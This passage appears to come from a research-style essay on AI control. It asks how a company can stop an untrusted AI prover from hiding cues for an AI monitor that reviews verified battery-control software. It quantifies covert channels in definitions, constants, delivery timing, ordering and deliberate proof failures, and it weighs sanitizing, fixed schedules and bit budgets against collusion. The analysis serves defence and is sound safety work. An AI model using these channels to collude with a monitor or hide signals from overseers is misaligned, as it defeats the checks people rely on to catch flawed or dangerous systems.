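The battery company should expect a less favorable result than this one, for three reasons. First, every tool received the list of theorems that the original proof used. Second, the tools could also use Lean's general simplification rules, and in some cases an earlier theorem in the library was equivalent to the one they had to prove. Third, people wrote Mathlib carefully over many years and divided it into small theorems, whereas AI-generated libraries tend to have longer proofs.

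*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using 1,000 gaps that people had left in 78 Lean projects. Ordinary Lean tactics filled 8.4 percent of them. Kimina Prover, a small open model trained to write proofs, filled 1.8 percent on the first attempt and 7.7 percent within 32 attempts. The best general models working without feedback filled 20.5 percent within 32 attempts, and an agent based on Gemini Flash, which could correct its mistakes, did better. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably fill many more gaps. People may also have already filled the easy gaps, so the results could understate how well the tools would do on an ordinary set of lemmas.

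Nobody appears to have measured how many of a strong AI system's theorems a weaker, trusted prover can prove again. Based on the results above, my rough guess is that it could prove between a tenth and a third of them without hints from the original proof, and between a quarter and two thirds if given the list of premises that proof used. The lower end of each range seems more likely for a new project such as the battery software.

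Suppose a trusted tool can find its own proofs of 130 of the battery software's 500 lemmas, or 26 percent. The prover's proofs of the other 370 could still carry about 700 bits to the monitor, at 1.9 bits each, even after renaming and re-elaboration. The company would do better to give the monitor only the verdicts on those 370 lemmas.

It should also avoid revealing which 130 lemmas the tool proved. If the tool used hints, the prover could have influenced which lemmas it proved by making some hints less helpful. Small changes can greatly affect automatic tools. *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) tested changes to the search inside `grind`, a powerful Lean tactic. When the changes were always active, `grind` solved some goals it had previously missed but failed on others it had previously solved.

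The company could raise the success rate by requiring the prover to divide its argument into steps small enough for the tool to prove. Sledgehammer's results suggest that this works well if the steps are short. But the prover would then supply more lemma statements, and each one gives it more choices. If the monitor reads these statements or proofs based on them, the company has only moved the choices to another part of the artifact.

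### Two provers with the same habits

A second AI system could prove more theorems than a conventional tool. If the company gives it only the public problem, its proof can't depend on anything in the first prover's artifact, but the proof could still contain cues.

If the second prover is a copy of the first, both receive the same theorem, including its assumption that the charge sensor never fails. If the first copy responds to that assumption by writing a cue for the monitor into its proof, the second may do the same. The equation I(M;B|S,K) = 0 can still hold, because the cue could be predicted from the problem and the shared weights. The equation rules out a transfer of information from one proof to the other, but the second copy can produce the cue without one.

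Engineers met a similar problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between their outputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method dates from 1978 but remained expensive, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with it again.

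The method depends on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, the vote fails on about three inputs in a million. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote fails on one input in a thousand, as often as a single version would.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 versions of one program, each by a different programmer, and ran a million tests on every version. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. The researchers rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, but limited this conclusion to the program in their experiment. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the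 work, and the researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misrepresented what they had done.

Shared mistakes are less dangerous in formal proofs than in programs, because the kernel rejects a wrong proof however many provers agree on it. The danger is that two provers will make the same valid choices for the same reasons. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still behaved alike, and two language models have more in common than two programmers if their developers trained them on much of the same text. The findings on subliminal learning and the similarity of models' mistakes give further reason for concern, though none of these studies were about cues in proofs.

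Testing can't easily settle the matter. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when failures have to be extremely rare, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiments. Similarly, if both provers would use a cue in only one artifact in a thousand, the battery company would need thousands of artifacts to see this happen a few times, and it would also have to recognize the cue.

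### Trusting the tools that replace the proof

A conventional prover such as Vampire avoids this problem, since it isn't a language model and doesn't share the first prover's training. But language models may have helped write it. Bodingbauer and Kovács disclose that they used GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 to implement and refine parts of Vampire-Hammer. Nothing suggests that these models did anything wrong. But if the battery company's prover were one of them, it would have had a chance to influence the tool meant to replace its proofs. Since the kernel can't detect a signal in a valid proof, the company would have to review the tool's source code.

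Even clean source code might not be enough. In a famous lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how an attacker could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. The altered compiler inserts malicious code into other programs and into new versions of itself, so the attack survives even though nobody can find it in any source code. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposes a test for this:

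1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The two compilers may produce different machine code in the first step, but the resulting programs should behave the same way. The second step should therefore reproduce the suspect compiler exactly. If it does, the suspect compiler matches its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same attack. The second compiler can be slow or old-fashioned, as long as it compiles the code correctly.

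The battery company could use this method to check the compilers that build its sanitizer, but not to compare proofs. A given compiler should always produce the same output from the same source code, whereas two honest provers will usually find different proofs of the same theorem. For proofs, the company can compare only the statements proved. Wheeler's test also can't detect malicious instructions that are visible in the source code, so someone still has to review that code.

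### Proving that a proof exists

The company might not receive the proof at all if the prover's developer wants to keep it secret, for instance because it would reveal details of a confidential program. zkPi, a 2024 Stanford project, uses zero-knowledge proofs to produce a short cryptographic certificate that a given statement has a Lean proof, without showing that proof.

zkPi translates the work of checking a Lean proof into a large system of equations. The prover produces a certificate showing that it knows a solution, and anyone can verify the certificate without learning the solution. zkPi handles only part of Lean's logic. For example, it leaves out quotient types, which mathematicians use to treat different objects as equal.

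Giving the monitor a certificate of this kind would not rule out a hidden message, even though the certificate is short and reveals nothing about the steps of the argument. Like other ordinary zero-knowledge proofs, it depends on random numbers, and an untrusted prover could choose those numbers to encode a message.

The method of Abdolmaleki and colleagues can't remove this freedom, because most theorems have more than one Lean proof. With some kinds of zero-knowledge proof, anyone can replace the random part of a certificate with fresh random numbers, much as a reverse firewall does. More simply, the battery company could verify the certificate itself and give the monitor only the result.

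## The signals that remain in statements, programs and behavior

A monitor that receives only a verdict on the proof still has to read the theorem, the definitions behind it and the control program. Renaming, re-elaboration, canonical forms and independent proofs all work because the company doesn't care which valid proof it gets. The prover can also signal through its choice of how full the battery may get and what the program does when demand jumps. The company cares about those choices, so a sanitizer can't remove them without removing something the company asked for.

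Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment showed that signals carried by meaning can survive aggressive paraphrasing. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two language models work together repeatedly, a choice among equally accurate statements can come to carry a private value.

### Definitions and theorem statements

Suppose the company asks for safe charge limits but leaves the exact numbers to the prover. Here are three definitions it might write, with the charge in whole percent:

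```lean
def safeA (charge : Nat) : Prop := 10 ≤ charge ∧ charge ≤ 90
def safeB (charge : Nat) : Prop := 10 ≤ charge ∧ charge < 91
def safeC (charge : Nat) : Prop := 10 ≤ charge ∧ charge ≤ 89
```

The first two agree on every whole number, so a sanitizer could safely turn one into the other. (If the charge could be a fraction, 90.5 would satisfy only the second.) The third sets a different limit. If the company would accept any whole-number limit from 80 to 90, the prover's choice among the eleven can carry about 3.5 bits. A sanitizer that changed 89 to 90 would remove the signal, but the monitor would then review a different guarantee from the one the prover proved.

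A more ambitious sanitizer might treat two theorems as the same whenever each implies the other. That removes far too much:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (p : P) (q : Q) : P = Q :=
  propext ⟨fun _ => q, fun _ => p⟩
```

If P and Q both have proofs, each implies the other, and propositional extensionality makes them equal. By this standard, the battery's guarantee is the same theorem as one plus one equals two. The sanitizer could replace both with `True`, and the monitor would learn nothing about the battery. A useful sanitizer has to make far fewer changes, for instance only renaming, sorting and applying a fixed list of simplifications, and leave the remaining choices in the statement.

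### The world model

The world model has even more room for hidden signals, because it contains measured numbers. Suppose the prover gives the battery's charging efficiency as 0.913472, but the company's tests can establish only that it is about 0.913. The last three digits have 1,000 possible values, so they could hold about ten bits, and ten such constants could hold about 100 bits.

The sanitizer can round the constants and have the kernel recheck the proof, but the check may fail because a proof can depend on the exact digits. It is simpler for the company to supply the constants from its own tests before the prover starts.

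Rounding doesn't remove the prover's choice of what the model includes. For example, a model with temperature and one without it are each reasonable for some purposes, so the prover can choose either. The monitor must see that choice to judge the model.

### Why programs have no general canonical form

For programs, the ideal sanitizer would give two programs the same text exactly when they produce the same output for every input. No such sanitizer can exist. To see why, take any program p and define a second program that runs p for a limited time:

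watch(n) = 1 if p stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise

This second program always finishes, because it runs p for only n steps. If and only if p never stops, the second program gives the same outputs as a program that always returns 0. The ideal sanitizer would produce the same text for both programs in that case and different texts otherwise, so anyone could find out whether p ever stops by comparing the texts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every p.

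Lean normally requires functions to terminate, but this doesn't avoid the problem, since `watch` terminates too.

The argument rules out a sanitizer that works for all programs, but the company could accept only programs from a class that has canonical forms. Suppose the controller reads the charge in whole percent, from 0 to 100, and the demand at one of 50 levels. That gives 101 × 50 = 5,050 possible inputs, and a table of the controller's responses to them describes its behavior completely. All programs with the same behavior yield the same table, however the prover wrote them. If the controller also has a memory with a limited number of states, the company can reduce it to the smallest equivalent machine, which is unique apart from the names of its states.

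Adding three inputs with 100 values each would increase the number of situations in the table to about five billion. The table also preserves every choice the prover makes about what the controller does. If two charging rates are safe in each of 20 situations, the prover can choose among 2²⁰ tables, enough to hide 20 bits. The company can remove those bits by adding a rule, such as always using the lowest safe rate, but that might make the battery less profitable.

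### Reference programs and fixed compilation

Sometimes the company knows exactly what a program should compute and only wants a faster version. It can then write a simple reference program itself and require a proof that the prover's version always gives the same result:

```lean
def doubleA (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
def doubleB (n : Nat) : Nat := 2 * n

example : doubleA = doubleB := by
  funext n
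  show n + n = 2 * n
  omega
```

If `doubleA` is the company's program and `doubleB` the prover's, the monitor needs to review only `doubleA` and the verdict, so the prover's freedom in writing `doubleB` no longer matters. This would work for a sorting routine inside the battery software, but not for the charging strategy, which the company couldn't write itself. Two programs with equal results can also differ in speed and memory use, and the supporting code can still have faults. A monitor that never saw the fast program couldn't have found the denial-of-service weakness in lean-zip.

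Where neither method applies, the company can compile the prover's source code itself, with a fixed compiler and fixed settings, and give the monitor the compiled version. Compilation removes comments, layout and most local names, and an optimizing compiler also deletes some unused code and does simple calculations in advance. The prover would also lose the direct choice between equivalent machine instructions, which El-Khalil and Keromytis used to hide data. Two different algorithms would still compile to different code, and the monitor would find compiled code harder to review than the source.

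The company could also have a second system write the program independently, as it might for a proof. The second program wouldn't depend on the first prover's choices, but it would only be guaranteed to meet the specification. A proof that the kernel accepts is at worst unhelpful, whereas a controller can meet an incomplete specification and still damage the battery. Christiano raises a similar problem in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. Even if the method he later gave up had kept the untrusted system from picking the solution, it would have given no protection where a typical solution is dangerous.

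### Order, timing and failure

A prover's behavior also reveals information. Even if the company sorts the lemmas in each file, the order of 20 theorems can carry a signal if the monitor receives each one as the prover finishes it. The table gives upper limits on how much information several kinds of behavior can carry.

| What the monitor can observe | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which 20 of 40 possible theorems the prover attempts | log₂ of the number of selections | 37 bits |
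| The order of 20 theorems | log₂ 20! | 61 bits |
| The delivery time of 20 theorems, to the second, within ten minutes each | 20 × log₂ 600 | 185 bits |
| Whether each of 1,000 theorems passes or fails | 1,000 × log₂ 2 | 1,000 bits |

The last figure requires the prover to fail half the time, so it would give up about 500 theorems to send 1,000 bits. If it can fail only five percent of the time, the limit falls to about 286 bits. A stricter cap reduces the number of bits proportionally less than the number of failures, because the choice of which theorems fail carries information. Ten failures can fall among 1,000 theorems in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, which is enough for about 78 bits, or nearly eight bits per failure.

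Unintended failures would garble such a message, since the monitor is no better than the company at telling them from deliberate ones. In the collusion-free games of Lepinski and colleagues, any player may abort and so could send a similar signal.

### Fixed schedules and batches

The company can remove the signals in the first two rows of the table by choosing the theorems itself and passing the results to the monitor in an order it fixed beforehand. To limit signaling through timing, it needs a deadline and a fixed release time, as in Christiano's ten-minute rule. When a commenter on his post asked about a system that knows it can't find a proof and waits as long as possible before replying, Christiano answered that waiting has no effect because the report comes out at the same moment anyway. An answer that misses the deadline counts as a failure, so the prover can use timing only to choose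 between pass and fail.

Releasing results less often limits what the prover can signal through timing, but it delays urgent repairs. If the company releases finished results every hour, and a proof might be ready at any of 24 releases, the choice of release can carry 4.6 bits. With a single release at the end of the day, that choice carries none. The company should also hide the length of the original file, the computing time and any record of the tools the prover used, since the prover can vary all of these.

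Reporting results in batches can limit what the monitor learns from failures. Listing which of 1,000 theorems failed can convey up to 1,000 bits. Reporting only the number of failures, which has 1,001 possible values, can convey about ten bits, and reporting only whether the whole batch passed can convey one. The company could also have people or another prover supply the missing proofs, and show the monitor nothing until the batch is complete. If the company allows enough time for this and keeps to a release date set in advance, the monitor learns nothing from the failures.

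None of this works unless everything the two systems exchange passes through the company. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues explain that if one-way functions exist, protocols using ordinary communication can't both offer any reasonable degree of privacy and prevent hidden messages. They instead route all communication through a mediator, aiming to prevent collusion if the mediator is honest and to keep the usual security guarantees even if it isn't. For the battery software, the company is the mediator. If the prover and monitor run on one computer and the monitor can notice when the prover is busy, a fixed release schedule won't stop the prover from signaling that way.

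### A budget for what remains

The most direct way to limit signals in statements is to have people write the statements before the prover starts. The definitions, limits and constants are then part of the public problem S, so the prover can't use them to send signals. If people only approve a draft by the prover, the statement still contains the prover's choices. People have to write the final version from their own requirements, or at least settle each open choice by a rule that doesn't depend on the draft.

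For the remaining signals, the company can use the entropy bound to set a bit budget, which limits how much information the prover's choices may carry in one task. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives a version of the bound for communication rates, in which a perfectly hidden message can carry at most H(D)/E[|c|] bits per unit of text, where H(D) is the entropy of the ordinary output and E[|c|] is its average length. For a cue, the total matters more than the rate, because a single cue can do as much harm in a very long file as in a short one.

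Here is a budget for one part of the battery software, with 20 theorems whose proofs the monitor never sees:

| Source | Without remedies | With remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Upper charge limit | 3.5 bits | 0, because the company sets it |
| Ten measured constants | 100 bits | 0, because the company supplies them |
| Response in 20 open situations | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Delivery times, including order | 185 bits | 0, because of the fixed schedule |
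| Passes and failures | 20 bits | 1 bit, for the whole batch |
| Total | 328.5 bits | 21 bits |

These are upper limits, and a prover that wants to avoid detection could use only part of them. But if the company has overlooked a source, the true total may be much higher than the budget.

Budgets add up over time. Let B₁, B₂ and so on be everything the monitor receives in successive tasks, and let bᵢ limit what the i-th task can reveal about the message M to someone who already has the earlier ones. Then

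I(M;B₁,…,Bₙ|S) ≤ b₁ + … + bₙ

This holds even if the prover adapts each task to the ones before it. Fifty tasks with 21 bits each could carry up to 1,050 bits. The company can make it harder to combine these bits by giving each artifact to a new copy of the monitor with no memory of earlier artifacts. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, receivers that had lost their history with the sender generally performed near chance, although in one game a receiver still recovered most of the private values. A new copy has the same weights as the old one, so this doesn't remove a convention that the monitor had from the start.

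A budget of 21 bits is too small for a detailed plan or a long set of instructions, but even one bit might be enough for a cue to keep quiet. To guard against that, the company would have to remove the 20 open responses as well, or keep testing the monitor with planted errors.

### A proposal for certified limits

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proposes certifying limits of this kind for messages between AI agents. A message enters the shared record only if a small program accepts it. The program checks, among other things, that the message has a fixed format, that any random choices use public random numbers, and that the message connects correctly to the record so far.

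The main theorem says that the hidden information in the whole record is at most

Σ (cₜ + rₜ)

Here cₜ is the hidden information in the content of message t, and rₜ is an allowance for channels that the program doesn't fully close, such as timing and tool use. The proof is a short calculation, but the result holds only if the allowances are correct. If an operator allows one bit for timing and the real figure is five, the certified limit is wrong, and the operator can't detect the mistake from the theorem. A second theorem gives a lower bound: if N valid options remain and the sender can choose freely among them, the choice can carry about log₂ N bits. In the battery example, 2²⁰ acceptable tables leave 20 bits.

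The experiments are much weaker than the theorems. The work is a March 2026 preprint by a single author, without peer review, and its tests with real language models used small ones, with seven or eight billion parameters. Several headings refer to a watermark, although the protocol doesn't contain one in the usual sense. The main measure is how much more often a decoder guesses the hidden information than someone who always gives the likeliest answer:

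| Treatment of messages | Decoder's advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.315 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.241 |
| Sanitizing | 0.181 |
| Checking the format only | 0.000 |

The full protocol also scored 0.000 in its strictest tests. The results therefore don't show that its cryptographic parts add anything to a simple format check, although Tailor argues that they matter against stronger attackers. These parts are also slow, taking about 27.5 seconds per message when every message is proved. A result from the tests with real models fits the theory better, since the decoder's advantage reached 0.35 for planning and negotiation, where many answers are acceptable, but only 0.02 for summaries.

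The battery company could reasonably adopt the fixed formats and declare an allowance for every open channel. It shouldn't treat a certificate from this protocol as evidence that its prover and monitor can't collude.

### What sanitizing costs an honest monitor

If the monitor is honest, every sanitizing step only makes its work harder, because the parts a sanitizer deletes often reveal mistakes. A prover that isn't colluding might write in a comment that it has ignored overheating for now, or name a lemma `temporary_fix`. A very long proof of something that looks obvious can suggest that a definition doesn't mean what its name implies.

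The route of a proof can be just as revealing:

```lean
theorem charge_ok (demand charge : Nat)
    (low : demand < 5) (high : 10 < demand) : charge ≤ 90 := by
  omega
```

This theorem holds only because no demand is both below 5 and above 10, so it does not limit the charge. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in real software the two conditions might be in separate files, hidden behind several definitions. If the prover wrote a helper lemma proving that the conditions contradict each other, an honest monitor that read the lemma would immediately detect that the theorem was empty. A monitor that received only the statement and the verdict would have to find the contradiction itself.

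The company can safely restore some of this information. It could require a proof that at least one situation meets all the conditions, and tell the monitor only that the kernel accepted the proof. The monitor shouldn't see which situation the prover picked, because the prover could use that choice to send a signal. This test catches theorems whose conditions can never all be met, but not a model that leaves out temperature.

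Rewriting can also introduce errors, as it did in the loan summaries. One paraphrase that Dineen and colleagues examined changed logs that were merely available into logs under active review. If the company kept a prover's explanations but reworded them, no kernel could check that the new wording was still accurate.

### The raw file, the sanitized file, or both

The company therefore has to choose what the monitor reads. As an invented example, suppose an honest monitor finds a certain flaw 80 percent of the time in the raw file and 60 percent in the sanitized one. A monitor willing to collude doesn't report the flaw if it receives a cue. Without a cue, it reports flaws as an honest monitor would, because it can't tell which errors the company has planted. The last column assumes that the monitor has a 10 percent chance of being willing to collude, and that the prover sends it a cue whenever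 it can.

| What the company provides | Honest monitor | Colluding monitor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw file | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Sanitized file | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each file to a separate monitor | 80–92% | 60% | 78–89% |

With these numbers, the raw file is better than the sanitized one unless the chance of collusion is above 25 percent. A company that uses another developer's monitor and has tested it on many planted errors might reasonably put the chance lower than that. The raw file also makes sense if the prover wrote the definitions and the program. Sanitizing the proofs would then make the review harder and add little security, because the prover would still have plenty of room to hide a cue in the definitions and the program, which the monitor has to read.

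The sanitized file is the better choice if the two systems are copies of one model and people have fixed nearly everything except the proofs. This leaves little room for a cue, and an honest monitor loses less because it no longer has to judge definitions written by the prover. The 60 percent in the table depends on these conditions. If a cue can still get through, a colluding monitor may report nothing from the sanitized file either. It may also keep quiet without a cue if it wants so badly to have the controller installed that it will risk missing planted errors.

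If an alarm from either monitor stops the installation, using both files catches at least as many flaws as using the sanitized file alone, but it requires two reviews. The lower figure of 80 percent applies if the second monitor finds only flaws that the first also finds, and the higher figure applies if they miss flaws independently. Copies of the same model would probably be closer to the lower figure. The company would also have to investigate more false alarms, up to 20 percent of sound artifacts if each monitor wrongly objects to 10 percent.

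The two monitors must not communicate, or the one with the raw file could pass on the cue. A company with only one monitor could give it the sanitized file first, record its report, and then show it the raw file. The monitor may then report more problems but not withdraw any.

Disagreements between the two reports are worth investigating. The raw file contains everything in the sanitized one, so the monitor that reads the raw file should seldom miss a flaw that the other monitor finds. If it catches errors that the company planted after the prover finished, but repeatedly misses real ones that the other monitor reports, the prover may be marking the flaws it wants ignored.
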